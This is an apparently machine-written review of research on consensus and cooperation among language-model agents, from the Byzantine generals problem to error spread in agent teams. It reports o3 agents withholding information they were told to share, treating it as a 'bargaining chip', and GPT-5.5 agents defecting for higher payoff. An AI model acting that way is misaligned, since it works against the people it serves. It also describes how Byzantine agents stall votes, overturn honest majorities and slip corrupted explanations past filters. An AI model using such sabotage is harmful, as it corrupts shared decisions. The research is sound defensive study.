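Agents have to agree on a joint plan before they can each do their part in it. Some of them may malfunction or lie, even telling different members different things. Around 1980, computer scientists worked out how many such members a group of computers can tolerate. Researchers have recently begun to test how close groups of language-model agents come to that limit.

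### The Byzantine generals problem

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, presented the problem as a story, which gave Byzantine agents their name. Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends the others, the lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat, but any of the generals may be a traitor. They need a procedure that meets two conditions:

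- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

Three generals cannot meet both conditions if one may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 claims that the commander said to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may be a traitor who gave the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in either case and so must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey an order to retreat. If the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants therefore do different things.

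A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each of the others has two true versions and one false. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they reach the same conclusion.

A group with f traitors needs at least 3f+1 members to reach agreement. To see why, suppose six generals had a procedure for coping with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the three would reach agreement despite the traitor, which is impossible.

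Lamport and colleagues also gave a procedure that works for any group of at least 3f+1, but it needs many messages. Passing on a single order takes 9 messages among four generals, 156 among seven and 3,609 among ten.

Unforgeable signatures remove the limit if the generals can tell when a message is missing. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order, and a commander who signs two different orders gives the loyal lieutenants proof of treason. But the limit returns if messages can be delayed for an unknown time, as *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) assumes. A group of 3f+1 then cannot wait for everyone, since f faulty members may never answer, so it must decide once 2f+1 have signed. Any two sets of 2f+1 members share at least f+1, so at least one honest member belongs to both and will not sign two conflicting decisions.

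Tolerating faults in almost a third of the members leaves a wide margin if failures are independent. When each member has a 1% chance of being Byzantine, a group of four exceeds its limit about 0.06% of the time, and a group of ten about twice in a million. But if all the agents run on one model and a single flaw makes them all faulty at once, a larger group is no safer than a smaller one.

### Safety and liveness

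Computer scientists distinguish between safety, meaning that a group never reaches a wrong agreement, and liveness, meaning that it does reach an agreement. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out the standard requirements for both in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*. Safety requires that correct members never decide on different values and that the value they choose comes from a correct member. Liveness requires that every correct member eventually decides.

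Safety and liveness are each easy to achieve alone. A group that never decides is safe, and a group whose members each immediately choose their own value has liveness but no agreement. Requiring more members to confirm a decision usually improves safety but weakens liveness. For example, if all ten members of a group must approve, one silent member can block the decision forever.

Standard procedures also assume that members keep a value once they accept it, whereas language-model agents may change their answers after reading one another's reasoning. Ruan and colleagues measured this on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After an exchange of answers, Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of its 100 answers and DeepSeek-R1 changed one. The changes raised Llama's accuracy from 43% to 79%, but they also mean that a majority in one round may disappear in the next. Ruan and colleagues' system can therefore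 require an answer to keep its support for several rounds. The system assumes that faulty agents stop responding, so it does not protect against agents that lie.

### Agreement among small language models

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested agents on a very simple task, agreeing on a whole number from 0 to 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another, and each started with a random one. In every round, they proposed numbers with short justifications, read all the proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of them voted to stop, or without a result after 50 rounds. An agreement was valid if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

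The first 600 games had no faulty agents. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models. They reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of games (67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with Qwen3-8B). Most of the other games ran out of time, so the agents had much more trouble with liveness than with safety.

The agents could have solved the task at once with a fixed rule, such as adopting the lowest number, because they all saw the same proposals. Their instructions were instead to look at what most agents were proposing, which helps little when all the numbers differ.

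Valid agreement fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Under the unanimity formula, it would have fallen to about 5% if each agent independently had the same chance of preventing agreement. The averages combine results from two very different models, which could make the decline look smaller. Stalls also probably affect the whole group at once, because all the agents read the same history.

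Warning agents about possible traitors caused some of the failures. In games with no traitors, groups of Qwen3-14B agents succeeded 75.4% of the time when their instructions did not mention possible traitors, and 59.1% of the time when they did. The warning also roughly doubled the time they needed. This resembles strategic compounding, in which agents cooperate less because they expect others to fail.

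Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse, again mostly because the agents stalled. The Byzantine agents had less power than Lamport's traitors because they had to send everyone the same message, but they could refuse to vote to stop. In a group of 12 with four Byzantine agents, stopping takes eight votes. If the Byzantine agents withhold theirs, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round.

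### Discarding extreme values

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, improved agreement by adding a filter from classical computer science. Each honest agent does the following in every round:

1. It sorts the numbers it has received from lowest to highest.
2. It removes the f lowest and the f highest.
3. It chooses its next number using only those that remain.

Suppose two of seven agents are Byzantine and the seven numbers are 1, 18, 20, 21, 23, 24 and 49. With f = 2, the filter removes 1, 18, 24 and 49, and leaves 20, 21 and 23. Two of the discarded numbers, 18 and 24, were honest, but losing them does little harm because the remaining numbers are close together.

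A Byzantine number passes the filter only if it lies within the range of the honest ones. If it passes, the filter has removed f higher numbers. At most f−1 of these came from the other Byzantine agents, so at least one honest number was higher. For the same reason, at least one honest number was lower.

In the classical procedure, agents then average the remaining numbers, so their numbers gradually converge. Anand and Pappas instead gave the remaining numbers to a language model and let it choose. They used 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model than Qwen3-8B. The agents succeeded if they all held the same number after a fixed number of rounds. This task was easier than that of Berdoz and colleagues because the agents did not have to vote to stop or agree on a number that an honest agent had started with.

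In theory, 15 honest agents can cope with up to seven Byzantine ones. Without the filter, they often failed when there were only two, but they almost always succeeded with it. The agents also did not need to know exactly how many others were faulty. In the games below, the filter always removed the six lowest and six highest numbers.

| Byzantine agents | Success without filter | Success with filter |
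|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten games, but the groups that used the filter succeeded in all 30 games, which would be unlikely if their true success rate were below 90%. The filter helped even when every agent was honest, probably because it also removed stray proposals. A defence against deliberate sabotage can therefore also reduce the damage from ordinary mistakes.

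The Byzantine agents in this experiment were easy to defeat because they were told to push towards the extremes and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that a more sophisticated adversary could propose numbers inside the honest range. Such an adversary could not move the group far from the honest proposals, but it might keep the agents from settling on one number.

### Filtering written answers

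Agents cannot sort plans or explanations the way they sort numbers. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had each agent use its own model to score the answers it received. The agent then discarded up to a set number of answers that scored below its own and used the rest to revise its answer.

In one test, four agents running on GPT-5, two on GPT-4o and one adversary answered 30 commonsense questions. An earlier method gave more weight to agents that reported high confidence, and the adversary always claimed to be certain. When all the agents could communicate with one another, the group's average accuracy under that method fell from 69% to 14%. With Lee and colleagues' filter, it stayed at 69.5%, about the same as before the discussion. The questions had definite answers, which agents on strong models could often check themselves.

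Filtering is harder when honest answers vary a lot. Xu and colleagues used a language model to measure how far each agent's explanation was from the group's centre. They added corrupted explanations that supported the same verdict as the honest majority. The filter accepted explanations within a distance of 0.65. More than a tenth of the honest explanations were over 0.99 away, while typical corrupted ones were between 0.58 and 0.85 away. Any limit strict enough to exclude most corrupted explanations would therefore have excluded many honest ones too. A stricter answer format reduced the variation among honest agents about twentyfold, but the corrupted explanations remained as far away as before. Groups that need to detect faulty members may therefore do better with short, standardised answers.

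Xu and colleagues also found that Byzantine agents could overturn an honest majority in their own protocol, which required 2f+1 signatures. Suppose eight honest agents split five to three in favour of calling the evidence for a claim insufficient. Two Byzantine agents vote with the minority and create a tie, which the protocol's published rule resolves in the minority's favour. The three honest and two Byzantine agents then provide the five signatures needed when f is 2. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote.

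### Converging on an arbitrary choice

In 2026, *Science Advances* published a result that seems to contradict these difficulties. Groups of up to 1,000 agents settled on the same arbitrary choice without being told to agree. An earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), describes the experiment. Half the agents started with one meaningless label and half with another. The software repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the others' current labels, and asked which label it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier choices.

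Most models tended to follow the majority. The probability that an agent chose a particular label was close to

½ × (1 + tanh(βM))

Here M is the share of agents that support the label minus the share that support the other, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% support a label, M is 0.2. At β = 1, the next agent chooses that label about 60% of the time, which preserves the split. At β = 3.75, it chooses that label 82% of the time, so the majority grows.

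For a group of N agents to agree fully, β must be above roughly ½ ln N. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the opposite label with a probability of about e^(−2β), which acts like a failure rate ε under a unanimity rule. At β = ½ ln N, the expected number of dissenters, Nε, is about one. A group of 1,000 therefore needs a β of about 3.5, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.1%.

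For most models, β fell as the list of agents got longer. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups stop reaching full agreement at about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. The GPT-4 Turbo estimate has less direct support than the others because they ran only one complete simulation with 1,000 agents.

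Newer models may have no such limit. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 reliably followed even small majorities at every group size tested, though it measured individual decisions and did not run whole groups of these models. GPT-4o's β fell with group size, but the decline disappeared when the prompt stated how many agents supported each label. GPT-4o could also identify the more common label in long lists when asked. The limit therefore seems to arise because some models do not count carefully unless asked.

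### Why a convention is easier than a decision

Agents can form conventions without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents met in random pairs, tried to choose the same name, and remembered only their last few meetings. Populations of up to 200 agents still settled on a shared name.

These experiments leave out most of what makes the Byzantine generals problem difficult. Either label counts as a success, so the group cannot choose wrongly. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, the software gave every agent an accurate list, so no agent could tell different members different things. The agents also never had to recognise that they had agreed, because the researchers checked for agreement. Berdoz and colleagues' agents had to notice agreement themselves and vote to stop.

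A convention can also survive without unanimity. Suppose a tenth of the agents always support one label and the rest support the other. With β = 3.75, the formula predicts that each agent in the majority will keep its label 99.8% of the time. But the same tenth could easily have decided which convention the group adopted. If the other 90% had started evenly divided, the stubborn agents' label would have had 55% of the total support. The next agent would then have chosen that label 68% of the time, and its lead would probably have kept growing.

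Agents that follow the majority can therefore settle on a bad choice as easily as on a good one. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can override models' individual preferences. De Marzo told Öz that the experiment did not show that agents could work together on complex tasks (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026).

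### Evidence from stronger models

Both studies of agreement on a number used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the best models of late 2026. The success rates in these studies are therefore weak evidence of how often current frontier models would fail. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5, but with only one adversary, and most other tests of stronger models have included no faulty agents.

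When no agents are faulty, stronger models reach agreement much more often than weaker ones. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on 0 or 1 when each could talk only to its neighbours in a network. Groups running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet always succeeded, and those on the Gemini 2.5 models did so at least 99% of the time, compared with 67% for Llama 4 Scout. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 85% of the time in these groups but almost never in groups of 100.

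In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents all had to choose the same colour to earn anything. Half would earn more for red (£0.20) than for blue (£0.15), and the other half the reverse. Six open models reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games. ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 129 of 180, and its success depended heavily on who could see whom.

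| Network | Agents could message neighbours | No messages |
|---|---|---|
| A few well-connected hubs | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Neighbourhoods with many shortcuts | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Nine tight clusters of four | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Agents in a tight cluster see little beyond it. If they follow the majority of their neighbours, their cluster stays in agreement but may disagree with the next one. Messages helped because ChatGPT's agents used them to report which colours were common further away.

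Jones and colleagues' agents were all trying to agree. The game required all 36 to match, so one Byzantine agent that always chose the less popular colour could have blocked agreement in every game, however capable the other 35 were.

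## Cooperation in larger groups of language-model agents

Agents that have agreed on a plan still have to carry it out together. Several research teams have measured how much worse language-model agents perform when they work in groups of 2 to 100. The losses usually grow with group size, but seldom at the rate expected if agents failed independently.

### The loss in pairs

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle. It compared one agent that saw a whole puzzle with two copies of the same model that each saw part of it and had to talk to each other. On average, the pairs scored 28% lower than the lone agent. They scored 44% lower on spatial puzzles such as mazes, 24% lower on questions about relationships, such as family trees, and 15% lower on puzzles with constraints, such as scheduling meetings.

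Most of the loss came from the conversation rather than the reasoning. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues gave a lone agent the two partial views instead of the complete picture, so it had to combine them itself. On the spatial puzzles, the average score was 0.75 for a lone agent with the complete picture, 0.70 for a lone agent with the two partial views, and 0.43 for pairs of agents.

Sun and colleagues divide a good conversation into four stages:

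1. Grounding: the agents state only facts that one of them can actually see.
2. Querying: they ask each other for specific missing facts.
3. Integration: before answering, one of them writes out what both views together imply.
4. Re-derivation: the other agent works through the proposed answer again before accepting it.

In one failed run, an agent mixed up the rows and columns of its own map and told its partner about walls that did not exist. In another, an agent wrote out a combined map, proposed a route through a cell marked as a wall, and ended the conversation before its partner could check. Two thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two stages. About 13% contained all four, so missing stages do not explain every failure. Adding an instruction for each stage to the prompt recovered about 38% of the loss.

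Stronger models lost less of their score when working in pairs. The weakest lost about half, while GPT-5 fell from 0.994 alone to 0.932 in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles. Sun and colleagues did not test groups of three or more, where small losses between pairs of agents might add up.

### Splitting data among up to 100 agents

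*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits data evenly among 2 to 100 agents, which must exchange enough of it for every agent to give the right answer. On the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. On medium-difficulty tasks, such as computing running totals, agents mainly need results from their neighbours. On the hardest tasks, such as sorting all the data, any agent may need information from any other.

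Each agent's share of the data stayed the same size, so larger groups had more data to process. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent. They define the relative loss as

1 − (group's success rate / lone agent's success rate)

The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Agents | Easiest tasks: alone | Group | Relative loss | Hardest tasks: alone | Group | Relative loss |
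|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 82% | 15% | 80% | 41% | 49% |
| 10 | 77% | 51% | 33% | 60% | 9% | 85% |
| 50 | 33% | 18% | 46% | 27% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 100% |

On the medium tasks, the loss was 31% with two agents and 80% with fifty. Much of the fall in the groups' success came from the growing amount of data, since the lone agent's success also declined. The losses for the largest groups are also imprecise, because a lone agent's 10% success rate, for example, corresponds to about three successes in 30 runs.

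The relative loss grows much more slowly with group size than the unanimity formula predicts. Every agent needs data from the others, so if each one independently failed to contribute with probability ε, the group would keep (1−ε)^N of the lone agent's success rate. On the easiest tasks, pairs kept 85%, which implies a failure rate of about 8% per agent. At that rate, groups of ten would keep 44% and groups of 100 almost nothing, but they kept 67% and 50%. One likely reason is that the averages include both tasks that groups of any size can solve and tasks that most groups fail. Agents running on the same model may also tend to fail together.

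Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs and found three common problems, often in the same run. In 37% of runs, agents answered before they had enough information. For example, in a group of 100, one agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 others. In 30% of runs, the agents did not agree on a single answer, and in 29%, they had all the data but miscalculated the answer. On the hardest tasks, groups did worse when one agent emerged as a leader, because the leader had to process too much data.

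### Why holding still helps

Agents may also have to coordinate without talking. In a game called Group Binary Search, each player secretly submits a number every round, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target within 15 rounds. After each round, the players learn only whether the total was too high or too low and, in some versions, by how much.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared models playing this game with people from an earlier experiment. The table shows how often groups found the target when they learned the size of the error. The models could reason step by step before answering.

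| Players | 2–3 per group | 4–7 per group | 10–17 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 100% | 72% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 80% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 12% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 48% | 4% | 5% |

People also did worse in larger groups, and the better DeepSeek model roughly matched them. Each figure for the largest groups comes from only 20 games.

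The game is hard for large groups because a correction works only if the players do not all make it. Suppose the total is 1 too low, and each of N players independently raises its number by 1 with probability q. The group succeeds if exactly one player moves, which has probability

N × q × (1−q)^(N−1)

The chance that exactly one of ten players moves is 0% if everyone always moves, 1% if each moves half the time, and 39% if each moves a tenth of the time. Holding still reduces the number of players who need to coordinate. If nine hold still, the tenth can find the target alone.

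Some people seemed to discover that leaving their number unchanged could help the group. The share who kept the same number for an entire game rose from 4% in the smallest groups to 19% in the largest, and many others stopped changing their numbers as the total approached the target. No language-model agent kept the same number throughout a game, and most continued to change their numbers even when the total was almost right. Maini and colleagues suggest that the models may treat any change as progress. Copies of the same model also received the same feedback and often made similar guesses, so their corrections added up. On average, groups of models changed their total by 139% of the error, which overshot the target, while groups of people changed theirs by 77%.

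Mixing different models did not help. Mixed groups of four or more never found the target when they learned the size of the error. Training had more effect. Maini and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, for repeating its previous number when it gave a coherent reason. As training progressed, the model went from almost never repeating its number to almost always repeating it. Versions from partway through training often solved the most games, as one would expect when most players need to keep their numbers but someone has to change theirs.

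*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) provides the most data on how group size affects this game. In 7,150 runs with GPT-4.1, each additional member reduced the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 8%, which is not the same as each agent failing 8% of the time. If groups of three succeeded 90% of the time, this trend would give groups of 15 a success rate of 77%, while the unanimity formula would give 59%. Riedl chose groups of ten for the main experiments because they appeared to have the most difficulty, so success may not fall steadily as groups grow.

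Riedl also found that agents did better when their choices were more random, which could help identical agents avoid making the same correction. Maini and colleagues found that varying this randomness had little effect. Riedl's agents developed stable, complementary roles when he gave them different personalities and told them to think about what the others might do. But when Maini and colleagues told agents to develop distinct roles, most models took longer to find the target.

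### Help that costs nothing

Agents can also fail because they do not help one another. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents would help each other when they lost nothing by doing so. Ten agents shared 100 pieces of information. Each agent always had two tasks to complete, and each task required four pieces. Agents could see who held each piece, ask for it, and send copies to others while keeping their own. Their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

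A simple program that requested every missing piece and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Agents running on Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 161, and those on o3-mini completed 103. Agents on o3, a more capable model than o3-mini, completed only 34.

To separate inability from unwillingness, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested all the missing pieces, and the agents only had to send them and submit finished tasks. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the simple program's total.

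| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Agents running o3 could complete tasks when information arrived automatically, but they often did not send information to other agents. About 39% of their private notes contained language about withholding information or bargaining with it. In one note, an agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. Notes by Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information they shared, agents running o3 completed almost three times as many tasks.

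The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling is weaker. Without automation, its agents answered 95% of requests, and their notes almost never mentioned withholding information. They completed fewer tasks when the system made the requests, perhaps because they could not keep up with so many messages.

### Doubling the group from 10 to 20

Yadav and colleagues then doubled the group to 20 agents, which doubled the number of tasks it could complete to about 400. They report that pipeline efficiency, the share of tasks that agents submit once they have all the necessary pieces, fell from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 44.6% to 18.4% for o3. But these comparisons appear to mix two measures. The figures for 20 agents equal completed tasks divided by 400, while those for 10 agents do not equal completed tasks divided by 200.

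The next table shows completed tasks as a share of the nominal maximum (200 or 400) for both group sizes, along with the share expected if helpers failed independently and at the same rate in both groups. Doubling the group has little effect on how many other agents a task depends on. If agents start with equal shares of the information, a task initially needs help from an average of 3.1 others in a group of 10 and 3.6 in a group of 20.

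| Model | 10 agents | 20 agents, expected | 20 agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 81% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 62% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 37% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38% | 33% | 30% |
| o3 | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The expected figures are rough because a missed request may only delay a task. They still suggest that size itself made the work harder for some models, whose agents had to follow messages from twice as many others. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro declined more than expected, by a margin that chance variation between runs would not easily explain. DeepSeek-R1 declined most, but its results varied widely. GPT-5-mini's decline was small compared with the variation between runs, and o3 did not decline.

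### Groups with conflicting interests

Earlier experiments mostly studied dilemmas in which cooperating means giving something up. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, agents share a resource such as a fish stock, which collapses if they take too much. They managed it better when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. In another 2024 simulation, where strategies evolved over generations, cooperation depended on the model, and letting agents give up some of their own resources to punish others had mixed effects. A 2025 study of public goods games found that models trained to reason at length free-rode more than other models. Yadav and colleagues summarise these findings.

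In *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), groups of three, six and nine agents played a public goods game, dividing their money between a private and a group investment. Some agents received only a basic description of their character and the task, while others also received advice based on research into human teamwork. The table shows how often the agents chose the group investment.

| Model and instructions | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
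|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, basic | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, teamwork advice | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, basic | 0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, teamwork advice | 83% | 84% | 64% |

Claude's cooperation depended far more on the instructions than on group size, while GPT-5.5 rarely cooperated in any condition. Communication did not always help. In one failed run, the agents discussed their options and chose private investment. Chen and colleagues seem to have run each condition only once or a few times. In a trading task with groups of ten, for instance, the share of agents that completed their orders was always 0% or 10%. The differences between group sizes are therefore uncertain.

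These are among the newest models in experiments that vary group size. Most of the others date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. GPT-5's small loss in pairs suggests that newer models may avoid many of the mistakes in mazes and sorting tasks. But GPT-5.5's results show that a capable model can still defect when doing so gives it a higher payoff.

Agents can also appear more cooperative than they are. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a dilemma in which a group must collect enough contributions to avoid a shared loss. If the prompt states both the target and the number of rounds, agents can divide the burden equally. For example, six agents that must contribute 120 tokens over ten rounds can each give 2 per round without considering the risk or what the others do. Such a group would look cooperative even if its agents could not respond to a defector.

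The same study simulated selection by copying agents that earned more, as in the evolutionary models of reciprocity. Selection within a single group favoured the member that contributed least, and the group succeeded less often. In a larger, randomly mixed population, selection favoured agents that contributed exactly their fair share, provided the risk of a loss was moderate or high. This may be because the smallest contributor always does best within its own group but may do badly compared with the wider population if its group misses the target.

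Average cooperation rates are weak evidence of how individual agents will react to a failure. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people in a repeated dilemma on a network. The agents cooperated about as often as people overall, but responded differently to their neighbours' choices. A group of agents that matches the human average could therefore recover from accidental defections much better or worse than a group of people.

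### Independent failures or a harder task?

No single failure rate fits these results. The rate implied by the unanimity formula rose with group size among the coding agents in CooperBench, but on Silo-Bench's easiest tasks it fell from about 8% with two agents to 0.7% with 100. In both experiments, the task also grew with the group. The coding agents had to deliver one more feature for each added member, and larger groups in Silo-Bench received more data.

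Adding agents may do no harm when a group does not need every member. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) had groups of three and five agents discuss the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Their final scores were almost identical, at 0.789 and 0.798. Agents that started with a wrong answer corrected it slightly more often in groups of five (39% of the time, compared with 35% in groups of three). A single agent can solve this puzzle, so others can make up for one agent's mistake. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how much independent evidence each additional agent contributes, which would show when adding more stops being useful.

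An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by varying group size independently of the number of agents a task needs. Suppose each essential agent fails 5% of the time. If failures are independent, a task that needs two agents should succeed about 90% of the time, whether the group has two members or ten, and a task that needs all ten about 60% of the time. If the two-agent task succeeds less often when eight other agents are present, their messages must be making it harder. Yadav and colleagues came close to this design by doubling the group while the number of helpers per task stayed almost the same.

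Researchers should keep the total amount of data fixed too, and run a lone agent on the same task as a control. Recording each agent's success separately would show whether their failures were independent. Researchers could also silence agents at random with a known probability and check whether the group's success falls as the formula predicts.

Such an experiment would need to cover a wide range of group sizes. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* found that group size had a non-linear effect on a simple coordination game, and that the effect differed between models. So a trend between three and ten agents may not continue to a hundred.

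## How errors and cheating spread between agents

The unanimity and threshold formulas treat each agent's failure as independent of the others. But agents that work together reuse one another's output, so one failure can cause another. An agent can base its reasoning on another agent's false statement, or copy its way of cheating a test.

In the earlier example of 100 agents with a 1% failure rate, tolerating five failures raised the group's chance of success from 36.6% to 99.95%. If each error spreads to every agent, the chance falls back to 36.6%, because the group again succeeds only when no agent makes an error. Errors that spread are worse than a fault all the agents share from the start, because each added agent is another possible source of error.

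*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) contrasts agent teams with electronic circuits built from unreliable parts. A circuit can compute the same value several times and take the majority result. Agents working on different subtasks do not duplicate one another's work, so an error in any subtask can reach the final result unless someone checks for it.

### Errors along the way and errors in the result

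*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with and without such checks. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent.

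They also analysed the agents' traces, which record every step and message, and estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused. By this measure, teams without communication amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and teams with a coordinator that checked the work amplified them 4.4 times. The table's last column compares how often the finished tasks were wrong, calculated from the average success rates.

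| Team structure | Error amplification in traces | Average success | Failed tasks relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, outputs simply combined | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| All agents discuss | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator, plus some discussion | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Coordinator only | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The figure of 17.2 therefore does not mean that these teams failed 17 times as often as the single agent. That agent failed 53% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9 in the last column. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above what their averages imply.

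The 17.2 figure is also weak evidence that errors spread from agent to agent, because the independent agents never saw one another's work. Their errors reached the combined output because nobody checked them. Error amplification had no significant effect on success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams. But they used a single amplification value for each team structure, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the structures.

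Results depended much more on the task. With a coordinator, success in financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or looked at operations. In Minecraft planning, success fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 17.0% with independent agents. Crafting an object takes a few steps that depend on one another, and the teams used much of their budget dividing up work that one agent could do directly.

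Kim and colleagues built a statistical model to predict success from the properties of the task, the language model and the team. It explained about 37% of the variation (R² = 0.373) in configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler version that used only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the measures of coordination added little. The full model picked the best structure for 87% of the configurations left out. But for three newer language models on the web research benchmark, it always wrongly predicted that a coordinator plus discussion would be best.

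Measuring how each agent responds to wrong input may make it easier to predict how errors spread. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for six team workflows running on three Qwen models. They combined the agents' individual responses to predict how vulnerable the whole system would be. Across conditions, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed results, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression.

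### When an error grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists model a disease. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability τ, the transmission rate. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability r, the recovery rate. If s_i is the probability that agent i holds the claim now, the probability in the next round is

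(1−r) × s_i + (1−s_i) × [1 − Π(1 − τ × s_j)]

The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term is the chance that agent i already holds the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it does not hold the claim but picks it up from at least one of the agents it reads.

While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

τ × Λ > r

Here Λ is the leading eigenvalue of the network, the factor by which a message would multiply each round if every recipient passed it on to all their readers. In a fully connected team of four, each agent reaches three others, so Λ is 3. In a four-agent star, the central agent reaches three others, but each of those reaches only the centre, so the message triples every two rounds and Λ is √3, or about 1.73.

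Xie and colleagues estimated τ and r for two teams of four in which they had planted a false claim. In the star, τ was 0.42 and r was 0.08. 0.42 × 1.73 is 0.73, far above 0.08, so the number of agents holding the claim initially grows by a factor of 1 − 0.08 + 0.73 = 1.65 per round. In the fully connected team, τ was 0.26 and r was 0.10. The growth factor was about the same, 1.68, because the team had more links but each link transmitted less.

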